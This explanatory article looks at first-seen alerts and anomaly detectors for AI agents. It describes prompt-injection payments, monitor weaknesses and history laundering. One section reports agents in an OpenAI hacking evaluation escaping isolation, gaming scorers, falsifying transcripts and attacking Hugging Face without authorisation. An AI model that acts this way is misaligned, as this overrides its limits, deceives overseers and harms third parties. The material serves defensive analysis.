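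Xiao and colleagues made the alerts more manageable by grouping processes with similar activity and treating the frequent ones as false alarms. This cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%. There were a third as many groups as false alarms, so checking one process per group would reduce an analyst's work by two thirds.

The assumption that frequent activity is harmless can fail, though, because a highly repetitive attack could look routine. In the mining attack, Nodlink flagged more than 27,000 malicious items that came from just 112 distinct programs and other entities.

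### What people do with too many alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre had a security team of nine and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were correct matches with a legitimate explanation, such as an old program that the centre had decided to keep. An alert on a legitimate payment to a new supplier belongs in the same category, because the supplier really is new.

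*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts, and reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether a high share of false alarms also makes people worse at judging the alerts they do read. Its 52 volunteers judged alarms about users logging in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms for one group and 86% for the other.

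| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The extra time is a real burden, but the drop from 80% to 33% comes almost entirely from the base rate rather than from poor judgement. On average, people in the first group escalated 78% of true alarms and about 20% of false ones. At those rates, about 39% of escalations would be correct in the second group, which had 7 true and 43 false alarms. The measured average was 42%.

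An hour-long session with volunteers can't show how months of false alarms affect a professional. The share of false alerts in the experiment was also well below that of the company's first-seen alerts, 99.6% of which would be false. The paper discusses an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did miss more malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

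Teams also respond by changing the rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic, which people believe will catch more attacks, add significantly to analysts' workload. "Never seen before" is about as general as a characteristic can be. Teams usually fix a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from firing on a particular program, user or folder.

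Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. (A program did the counting, and when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 48 of 58 apparent additions were genuine.)

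One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies, which ransomware also does just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folder. They left a comment asking each user to exclude a list of the programs they run instead, but the folder exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because teams review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. They found no measurable difference in how long exclusions lasted when no other rule in the collection covered the same kind of attack. An ordinary program could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file locations by using the right file name. The study covers published rules, so it can't show how many companies use them unchanged or whether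 attackers have exploited the gaps.

Once an event has raised a first-seen alert, it joins the record, and later repeats raise no alert. If a tired reviewer approves a thief's account number on Monday, another payment to it on Tuesday will pass without an alert. Hopper's 30-day record limits this problem because old entries expire, but a quarterly task then raises a new alert each time.

### Novelty as one signal among several

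Risk-based alerting is meant to reduce the load on analysts without silencing any alerts. It scores each alert on several signals, and analysts start with the highest scores. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one computer within a day they suggest a break-in.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signals on eight collections of alerts. They treated first appearance as the extreme case of rarity. The table gives the best version of each signal. The weights are averages of the best weights for each collection.

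| Signal | What raises the score | AUROC alone | Weight in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Different kinds of alert on one machine within an hour | 0.87 | 44% |
| Accumulation | Many alerts on one machine within a minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| Severity | The level that the rule's author assigned | 0.72 | 12% |
| Irregularity | Alerts that don't follow a regular schedule | 0.57 | 10% |
| Rarity | Few alerts of the same kind within a day | 0.48 | 10% |

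The combination had an average AUROC of 0.92 on collections not used to set its weights. Without rarity and irregularity it scored 0.93, so the novelty signal added nothing measurable. In one collection with 44 true alerts among 9,186, an analyst who read the top-scoring tenth would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been sorted by severity.

Rarity failed because one attack can trigger thousands of identical alerts. In one collection, an attack caused 31% of all alerts in two short bursts, so its alerts looked common, while harmless email logins, which were spread over the day, looked rarer. Rarity's AUROC was 0.07 there, much worse than guessing, but 0.99 in another collection.

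These results are a somewhat unfair test of first-seen alerts. AUROC counts every alert in a burst, but an analyst may need only the first one to find the attack. The rarity score was based on at most a day of alerts, but a company can keep records for months. Yang and colleagues, who had four years of data, saw some promise in using rare alert patterns to pick out real attacks. Only one of the eight collections contained real users' activity.

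The best version of risk-based alerting uses alerts from after an event as well as before it, so it takes about half an hour to produce a full score. A version that used only earlier alerts scored 0.75. A company whose agent makes payments would have to hold a payment for that half hour or accept the weaker version.

Novelty is a much better signal when something else has already raised suspicion. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied work accounts known to be compromised. Its rule attributed a login to the attacker if it came from a country the user had not logged in from before, or from both a new region and a new type of device. In a hand-checked sample of 20 accounts, the rule had 94% precision and an 11% false-positive rate.

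Those two figures imply that at least 63% of the logins in the sample came from attackers. If only one login in 10,000 came from an attacker, the rule's precision would be about 0.09% at the same false-positive rate, even if it caught every attacker login. A company could therefore log first-seen events without alerting anyone, and check the log when a customer complains or another detector fires.

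### When is a review worth its price?

Checking an alert pays if

precision × loss averted by finding a true case > cost of the review.

If each review costs $20, the company whose alerts had a precision of 0.4% spends about $20 / 0.004 = $5,000 to find each true case. If a typical case is a stolen payment of $4,000, the company would save money by not reviewing the alerts.

The $20 is an assumption. D3 Security's *Security Operations Glossary* puts a proper investigation at 20 to 40 minutes, or roughly $20 to $45, and acknowledges that no official or peer-reviewed figure exists. D3 sells software that automates this work, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The five-minute look assumed earlier would cost about $5 at the same hourly rate, bringing each case to $1,250. If an AI reviewer could do the job equally well for 20 cents an alert, each case would cost $50.

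An average can also hide poor value at the margin. The company could compare only the names of tools, or compare their arguments as well:

| What the company compares | Alerts a day | True cases | Daily cost | Cost per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 11 | 1 | $220 | $220 |
| Names and arguments | 1,004 | 4 | $20,080 | $5,020 |
| Difference | 993 | 3 | $19,860 | $6,620 |

The finer rule catches cases at an average of $5,020 each, but the three extra cases cost $6,620 each to catch. If a case costs the company $6,000, the company would do better with tool names alone, or with something in between.

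The simple rule assumes that reviewers recognise every true case in time and that waiting costs nothing. A fuller version is

p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·d,

where p is the precision, s the share of true cases that the reviewer stops, L the loss from each, c the cost of a review and d the cost of delaying a legitimate item. If reviewers stop 80% of true cases and each delay costs $5, the break-even loss rises from $5,000 to about $7,800.

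Yearly totals are easier to compare for rare disasters. At $20 a review, the plain first-seen alert at Dropbox would have cost about $384,000 a year, and Hopper about $66,000. Suppose a company expects one such attack every ten years, causing $2 million in damage. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so Hopper would be worth having, but the plain alert would not, even if it caught every attack. If the expected damage were $20 million, both would be worth having.

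### Who pays when the new thing is legitimate?

When a company monitors its own staff, it bears most of the burden of a false alarm, but in other settings much of that burden falls on people who have no say in the alert threshold.

| New item | Who pays for the review | Who bears the delay or suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A first invoice from a new supplier | The buyer | The supplier, who is paid late |
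| An eyewitness photo | The newsroom | The photographer, and readers who wait for the news |
| A paper by an unknown author | The journal and its reviewers | The author |
| An original proof | Whoever checks it | The mathematician, and anyone who could build on the result |

Alerts on new suppliers are probably the easiest to justify. In the Hungarian tax data, new supply links in a year equalled 61% of the previous year's total. At that rate, a buyer with 200 suppliers would have 122 new ones to check the next year, which would cost $2,440 at $20 each. Preventing one misdirected payment of $4,000 would cover that. The supplier still has to wait for the check, and a week's delay may matter more to a small firm than to the buyer. The buyer can avoid most of that harm by checking the account details when it signs the contract, before any invoice is due.

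Eyewitness photos are harder to judge because, in the first hour, a missing match doesn't indicate whether a photo is fake or genuine. With the earlier figures, a newsroom that received 100 such photos and held every one without a match would stop 19 fakes and 76 genuine photos. The photographers who took the genuine ones may lose a sale or see others publish first.

The harm to new authors can be lasting. Many researchers start with theses and workshop papers, which indexes often lack, so a reference to a beginner's real work is more likely to look invented. If editors delete such references, the beginner loses citations that would have helped build a record. The ACL conference's organisers had experts review every flagged citation before rejecting papers, which shifted more of the burden from authors to the conference.

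A journal or newsroom that isn't harmed by these delays has a reason to flag too much. A social media platform may have a reason to flag too little, because it pays for reviews while the public bears most of the harm from a fake it lets through.

Original research aims to produce things that have no precedent. The news site Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was valuable because nobody had produced one in 167 years. A no-prior-record flag would have fired on it and on any of the failed attempts, so it could not have helped anyone tell the correct proof from the failures. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language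 in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few new things can be tested so decisively, but where such a test exists, running it is a better use of money than checking whether the item has been seen before.

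## Can actions without precedent reveal that an agent has gone wrong?

Few of an agent's actions can be verified as decisively as a computer can verify a proof, so several research groups have built detectors that compare what an agent does with what it did in earlier runs. These detectors can check whether the agent has taken an action before and where the action's details came from.

Suppose a user tells a company's agent to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt. The agent reads the file, then calls the payment tool with €4,000 and an account number. A search of the log shows that the agent has often made payments after reading a file, but has never paid this account. Tracing the account number shows that it came from the file, not from the user's message or the company's list of suppliers. The source matters because an outsider can write a bill but normally can't write the user's message.

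A check for precedent and a check for provenance can give different results. If the user types in a new supplier's account number, the payment is new but the number has a trustworthy source. If an email tells the agent to refund an existing customer, the account is familiar but a stranger chose it.

### Learning an agent's routine

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, concentrate on the first check. Their main example is an agent for a clinic. It reads a patient's description of their symptoms, fetches a list of valid keywords, gets a recommendation for one or more departments, and then collects a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns this routine from past runs in three steps:

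1. It arranges the tools in levels. The keyword tool comes first and the recommendation tool second. Orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in some runs and after it in others, so both go on the third level.
2. It splits each run into units that pass through every level once. A run that involves both departments gives two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
3. A language model writes down the conditions for each unit. If earlier patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule for orthopaedics lists both.

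TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way. It flags the run if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units have occurred before, a language model compares their conditions with the learned rules and flags any mismatch, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, collecting 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. Half of the abnormal runs were "unseen and malicious". In some of these, a user told the clinic agent to search for sensitive files, or a tool's response contained an instruction to ignore its previous command. The other half were "seen but abnormal", with a familiar sequence of tools but the wrong content, such as matching back pain with psychiatry. A flag based only on the order of the tools would miss these.

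The table shows how many of each 150 abnormal runs the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught, by itself and as part of TraceAegis.

| Abnormal runs | DeepSeek-V3 alone | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unseen and malicious | 120 | 141 |
| Clinic, seen but abnormal | 113 | 148 |
| Purchasing, unseen and malicious | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing, seen but abnormal | 84 | 130 |

The record of past runs helped most with the familiar-looking anomalies, because it showed the model which symptoms or purchases normally go with which steps.

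The number of false alarms follows from the other scores. TraceAegis caught 289 of the clinic anomalies with a precision of 0.967, so it raised about 299 alerts (289 / 0.967), of which 10 were false. The reported accuracy of 0.965 fits a test with 300 normal runs, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. The same calculation for the purchasing agent gives 21 false alarms in 300, or 7%.

Half of the runs in this test were abnormal. If only one clinic run in 1,000 were abnormal,

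precision = 0.963 × 0.001 / (0.963 × 0.001 + 0.033 × 0.999) ≈ 2.8%,

so about 35 of every 36 alerts would be false. For the purchasing agent, precision would be 1.3%.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the benchmark has no category for runs that are new but harmless. All the runs in the "unseen" group are malicious, and the normal runs all follow one fixed workflow. If the clinic opened a nineteenth department, TraceAegis would flag every referral there until somebody added such referrals to the record.

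The match rule also affects the number of false alarms. When the researchers left out the step that splits runs into units, false alarms for the clinic rose from about 10 to about 146 in 300, by the same calculation. Liu and colleagues explain that the learned rules then mixed up unrelated visits, with one rule combining gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

The comparison is deliberately loose. Two sets of conditions match if any item in one is similar to an item in the other, so "chest discomfort" can match "chest pain". This could be dangerous for payments, because if the conditions included both a supplier's name and its account number, a familiar name might be enough to let a thief's account number through.

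Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. In one attack, they hid a payload in a configuration file in a public code repository, and the agent wrote its report before running the checks that the report should have covered. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks on the agent's sequence of steps. The paper gives no count of false alarms on the company's ordinary runs, so we can't tell whether the company's staff could have kept up with the alerts.

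### Tracing a value to its source

Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, combine both checks. Their system makes the agent report where it got each argument of a tool call, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. From these reports it builds a provenance graph. It treats a source as untrusted if outsiders can write in it, as they can in incoming email. Three layers then examine each action that has lasting effects, such as a payment:

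1. A classifier looks at the shape of the graph, for example at how many arguments came from untrusted sources, without interpreting the retrieved text. It allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided. One version uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, with 17 measurements. The other uses 11 hand-written tests, such as whether two actions have ever followed each other in a normal run.
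2. Undecided actions go to an allowlist of account numbers, recipients and similar values from earlier normal runs. The action passes if these values are on the list and came from trusted sources. An unseen value stays undecided.
3. A language model judges the remaining actions. It compares the action with the user's request and with short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied the values.

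Novelty alone is therefore rarely enough to block an action. In the hand-written version, the first layer blocks an action only if it sets off a combination of warnings that occurred in past attacks but never in normal runs. It allows any action that matches no known combination.

The table follows four versions of the payment through the system. The last three adapt examples by Sequeira and colleagues.

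| Version of the request | New account? | Source of the number | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types in a new supplier's account number | Yes | User | Allowed |
| The file contains a new supplier's ordinary bill | Yes | File | The language model allows it |
| The bill ends with "use this account instead" and another number | Yes | File | The language model blocks it |
| The file contains a convincing fake bill | Yes | File | The language model probably allows it |

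In the last three versions, the account is new and the number comes from the file, so neither check can distinguish the honest bill from the two thefts. The language model can recognise the added instruction because bills don't normally contain commands to the reader, but the fake bill has no such clue. A bank's payee check might catch the fake bill if the thief has used the name of a real supplier.

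Tracing the source is most useful when a harmful action involves a value that also appears in legitimate actions. In one test, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction tells it to email an acquaintance, Lily White. Her address is on the allowlist because other users had good reasons to write to her. An allowlist alone would either let this attack through or block legitimate emails to her too. Agent-Sentry sends the case to the language model because the address came from an untrusted source, and the model finds that the user never asked for an email.

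Progent, an earlier system, takes the stricter approach and relies on written lists of permitted tools and values. On the same benchmark, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of normal runs.

### Normal runs of an unfamiliar kind

Sequeira and colleagues first tested Agent-Sentry on their own benchmark, which has 3,299 normal runs and 2,081 successful attacks across seven agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping. They kept all rewordings of a task together so that no task appeared in both the training and the test data. They then tested the trained system on 126 normal runs and 544 attacks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which use the same agents and tools but different tasks.

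| Version of the first layer | Test | Normal runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Precision if 1 run in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Own benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| Hand-written tests | Own benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| XGBoost | Older benchmarks | 64.4% | 90.9% | 0.3% |
| Hand-written tests | Older benchmarks | 79.1% | 95.0% | 0.5% |

The second test comes close to filling a gap in the TraceAegis benchmark, because it contains many harmless runs unlike those in the record. The XGBoost version's false-positive rate rose from 3.6% to 35.6%. Sequeira and colleagues give two reasons. Users in the new benchmark usually state at least one detail, such as the account number, whereas users in the older benchmarks leave all such details to a file or an email. Some tasks also need sequences of tools that the training data lacked.

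These errors are more disruptive than ordinary false alerts because Agent-Sentry blocks the action, so the user's task fails. The samples are small, though. The shopping agent's 45.5%, for example, is five of 11 runs.

The paper's abstract reports better results on the older benchmarks, with 95.1% of normal runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. But that version built its rules and allowlist from the same runs it was tested on, so the test included no harmless behaviour that was new to it.

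CaMeL, another defence, plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives, so it doesn't need a record of past runs. It blocked 99.3% of the attacks in the older benchmarks but allowed only 31.0% of normal runs.

The main measured benefit of using the record in Agent-Sentry is speed. With a carefully tuned prompt, the language model alone performed about as well as the full system, allowing 98.0% of normal runs in the new benchmark and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With XGBoost, the other layers settle all but 3.1% of decisions, which cuts the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.07.

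They may also make the system harder to fool. With an untuned prompt, the language model's results fell to 82.0% and 75.5%, and Sequeira and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can manipulate such judges. Their own tests replay recorded attacks, so they don't show how the judge would respond to text written specifically to persuade it.

Another weakness is that the agent reports its own sources. An agent under attack might report that the user supplied an account number that came from an email. Agent-Sentry checks the values against the text of their reported sources and earlier untrusted retrievals, but Sequeira and colleagues accept that this only reduces the problem.

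### Which parts of a log carry the evidence?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests how much of an attack is visible in different parts of an agent's logs. The agents used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they don't measure novelty, but the results show which details a record should include.

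A neural network given only the tool names, the length of each response and a short code computed from the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64. When given embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, the same type of network reached 0.917, and XGBoost reached 0.975. The attackers had mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs while the tools themselves stayed the same, so an alert for first-seen tool names would have had little to detect.

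| What the attacker changed | Share of attacks the network caught |
|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 36.8% |

Swapping the account number in a payment belongs in the last row. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value changes the embedding too little to stand out from normal variation. This further supports checking account numbers with an exact lookup.

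How researchers split their data can make a detector look much better than it is. When Zavrak split the runs at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUROC from tool names and lengths was 0.898 instead of 0.640. The detector had learned to recognise tasks, as some image detectors learn to recognise a dataset. The content scores may still be too high for a similar reason. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model, while the normal runs came from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's style.

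False alarms were also common. XGBoost flagged 7.1% of normal runs in the main dataset and 27.4% in a second, harder one. Zavrak mentions an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data.

MindGuard traces the influences on an agent's decision through the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its sources. It detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it works only for operators with access to the model's internals. Many companies rent their models from a provider and lack this access.

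### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, which makes it an example of conduct without precedent.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer.

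METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's own technical report describes how the company noticed the agents' behaviour:

| Date | What came to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to have access to the software store that hosted the board |
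| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network for open connections | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and the message board, but let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the software store | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took that store offline and restricted access; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual calls to systems that control identities and permissions | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

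The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after three of these warnings. The fourth warning, which led to the discovery, came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion separately and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

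Matching records, rather than a missing one, connected the two investigations. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident. The same outside storage account also appeared in both companies' evidence.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether its monitoring tools compared activity with past logs or looked for fixed patterns, so the incident can't show how well a first-seen alert works. Noticing strange behaviour also isn't enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or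 understand its significance.

Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to find attacks that nobody has shown them, so unusual network activity is expected and novelty is hard to interpret. That may be why staff let the June run continue. Checking the source of what the agents used would probably have been more useful than checking for novelty. The agents used strangers' login credentials that they had found on the public internet, which no evaluation task required. A rule against using credentials that OpenAI hadn't issued would apply to repeated uses as well as the first.

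### When harmful conduct becomes routine

Comparing each agent with its peers would have failed on the afternoon of 11 July, during the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents on the message board that didn't take part were the unusual ones. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in.

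Comparing agents with their own past would also have become less reliable over time. The first notes on a message board date from May, so by July a log would have contained two months of them. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for unintended tools more often as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded this. If a monitor keeps adding recent runs to its record, such behaviour gradually comes to look normal, a problem known as a contaminated baseline.

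The log itself may also be wrong. METR found that agents had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified tool calls, although the ones it noticed were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but the two accounts may refer to different logs. TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both depend on an accurate record of tool calls, and a monitor would be safer if it collected that record outside any system the agent can reach.

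Some signals from the incident don't depend on precedent. The agents often stated their plans openly in their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and METR found that they showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. OpenAI's auto-review feature also uses a second model to examine tool calls that need special permissions. When OpenAI later ran it on transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for ordinary runs, so we can't calculate what share of its flags would be correct.

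Staff could use task difficulty to decide which alerts to read first. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A first attempt to reach an unfamiliar server is therefore more worrying from an agent that has been stuck for hours than from one that has just started an easy task.

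### Agents with no fixed routine

Novelty detection suits the clinic agent because the agent performs nearly the same steps for every patient. A general-purpose assistant with 50 tools could combine them in 50³ = 125,000 different three-step sequences, before counting differences in the arguments. Most of these sequences would be missing from the log, and hardly any of those would be harmful. Sequeira and colleagues exclude general-purpose assistants from their system because it relies on agents having a limited set of functions.

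Tracing sources is also less informative for such agents. Even in Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, the XGBoost version blocked more of the GitHub and shopping agents' normal runs than of the other five agents'. These two agents mostly act on text written by strangers, such as bug reports and product listings. If an agent's job is to fix the bug that a stranger describes, an argument from an untrusted source is normal.

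A company can recover some of the clinic agent's regularity by keeping a separate record for each kind of task. An assistant that writes code, books travel and pays bills has no single routine, but its payments may still follow one. The company could let the assistant write code freely and compare only its payments with past ones. It could accept a new account number if it came from the user or the supplier list, and ask a person to confirm any other new number.

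## Can a false history defeat the check?

A company that pays any account on its supplier list gives thieves a reason to get onto the list. In general, if a missing record raises an alert and an existing one doesn't, anyone who wants to avoid the alert has a reason to fake a record. History laundering means giving a new item a false or borrowed past so that a lookup finds a record.

Some of these false histories can be bought. RAND lists citation counts among the measures for scoring a source's trustworthiness. Richardson (2025) reproduces a WhatsApp advertisement for a $300 package of Google Scholar citations. Citations to an apparent past client rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations.

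### Invented names that somebody registers

A failed lookup exposes an invented software package only until somebody registers the name. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov checked, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the other 22. Registration typically took about three months, so a lookup soon after the model's answer is better evidence than a later one.

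Part of Churilov's list was accidentally public during those months, which might have helped attackers choose names. However, only one of the 104 published names gained an entry, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. His main comparison rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but not a smaller one.

An entry can also be left over from an earlier attack. The models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. npm had replaced the malware with a placeholder for 13 of these names, so a lookup that tests only whether a name exists would still find them.

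Koi Security, a company that screens software, found a larger campaign in October 2025, with 126 malicious npm packages and more than 86,000 installs. Some packages had names that an AI assistant might invent, such as "unused-imports" for the real package "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". Every package had a register entry and its visible code looked harmless, but Koi's software detected the packages contacting a suspicious server during installation. Misal and Raj (2026) later identified 88 more packages. A security researcher allegedly made these, but Misal and Raj still classify them as malware.

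Durnas acknowledges in *What is Slopsquatting?* that we can't be sure attackers choose such names because models invent them. But the method can attract users. An empty package that a researcher registered under the invented name "huggingface-cli" got more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

Attackers can do the same with web addresses. *Phantom Squatting*, a study by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an address that two language models invented for a postal service's online shop. The researchers recorded it on 8 March 2026, and an attacker registered it on 31 March for a fake shop that stole payment details. The researchers noticed the same day because the address was on their watch list. About 250,000 other invented domains on the list had no owner at the time of the study.

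### Papers that exist only in citations

A fabricated reference can acquire a record without anybody registering it. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, as Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. These entries are useful for real works that aren't online, but they also let a paper that doesn't exist accumulate citations.

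Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper attributed to him that he had never written. He searched for the title and found it online with different authors and a different journal. One version had 43 citations on Google Scholar when Tay examined it. Some came from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the original error may have been human, although Tay isn't sure those dates are right.

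Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. ChatGPT said the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. In circular citation like this, each source appears to confirm the paper, but none of their authors has seen it.

Circular citation is older than language models. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg tried to find a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article". Neither the paper nor its journal existed, yet Web of Science, a large commercial index, showed almost 400 citations to it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) explains that the reference began as an example of the publisher Elsevier's preferred format. The citation count would have reassured anyone who did not look for the paper.

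Such copying is easy because researchers don't always check the references they use. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, and 41.5% admitted pasting reference entries without checking them. In 56,381 computer science papers, they also found 603 references to works that nobody could trace. One of these works appeared only in Google Scholar's citation records, which showed the same group of researchers citing it repeatedly. It may be a real document with restricted access, so even a careful search can't always settle whether a paper exists.

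### Old domains with new owners

Attackers favour new web domains, according to Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains*, so security filters often treat them as risky. An attacker can avoid this by buying an old domain. Infoblox, a company that monitors domains, found that in the first half of 2026 people re-registered about 50,400 lapsed domains a day under general endings such as .com, nearly 20% of all registrations under those endings.

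Many buyers of expired domains are honest. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* notes that legitimate businesses also want domains with an established reputation and existing links. But one malicious group controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent over $7 million on expired ones, according to an extrapolated estimate in TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. The group bought the former address of Rezilion, a cybersecurity company, and used it for malware, as Security Affairs' *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* reports.

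Infoblox detects these changes by keeping its own list of every domain it has seen. If a domain has been on the list for years but the official register shows its current registration began yesterday, somebody has re-registered it. This comparison can't detect a sale before the domain lapses, because the creation date stays the same. It also works poorly for many country-code domains, because their registers don't publish creation dates.

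### A valid signature on a false photo

In September 2025, a camera owner called Adam Horshack used a flaw he had found in one of the Nikon Z6 III's shooting modes to get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The content credential was technically valid, but it supported a false claim that the camera had taken the picture.

We know about this case because Horshack published it, and we can't tell whether anyone else had used the flaw secretly. Nikon suspended its signing service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that this only stopped new cameras from joining. Nikon also revoked its certificates, yet online verification tools still accepted the signatures because they did not check for revocation by default, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

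The revocation covered every certificate, so honest photographers also lost proof of origin for their genuine photos, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

### Copies that become a history

A false history can also form by accident. A fake picture may have no earlier copies when it first appears in the morning. By evening, hundreds of people may have reposted it in good faith, and anyone who searches for it will find their copies. Such a record can be very misleading, since Lin and colleagues found that exact matches repeated a falsehood more often than they debunked it.

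An invented package name spread in a similar way. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name "react-codeshift" to a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, which somebody added to a public repository in October 2025. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name, and all of them got it from that batch. Most were direct copies, and one was a Japanese translation.

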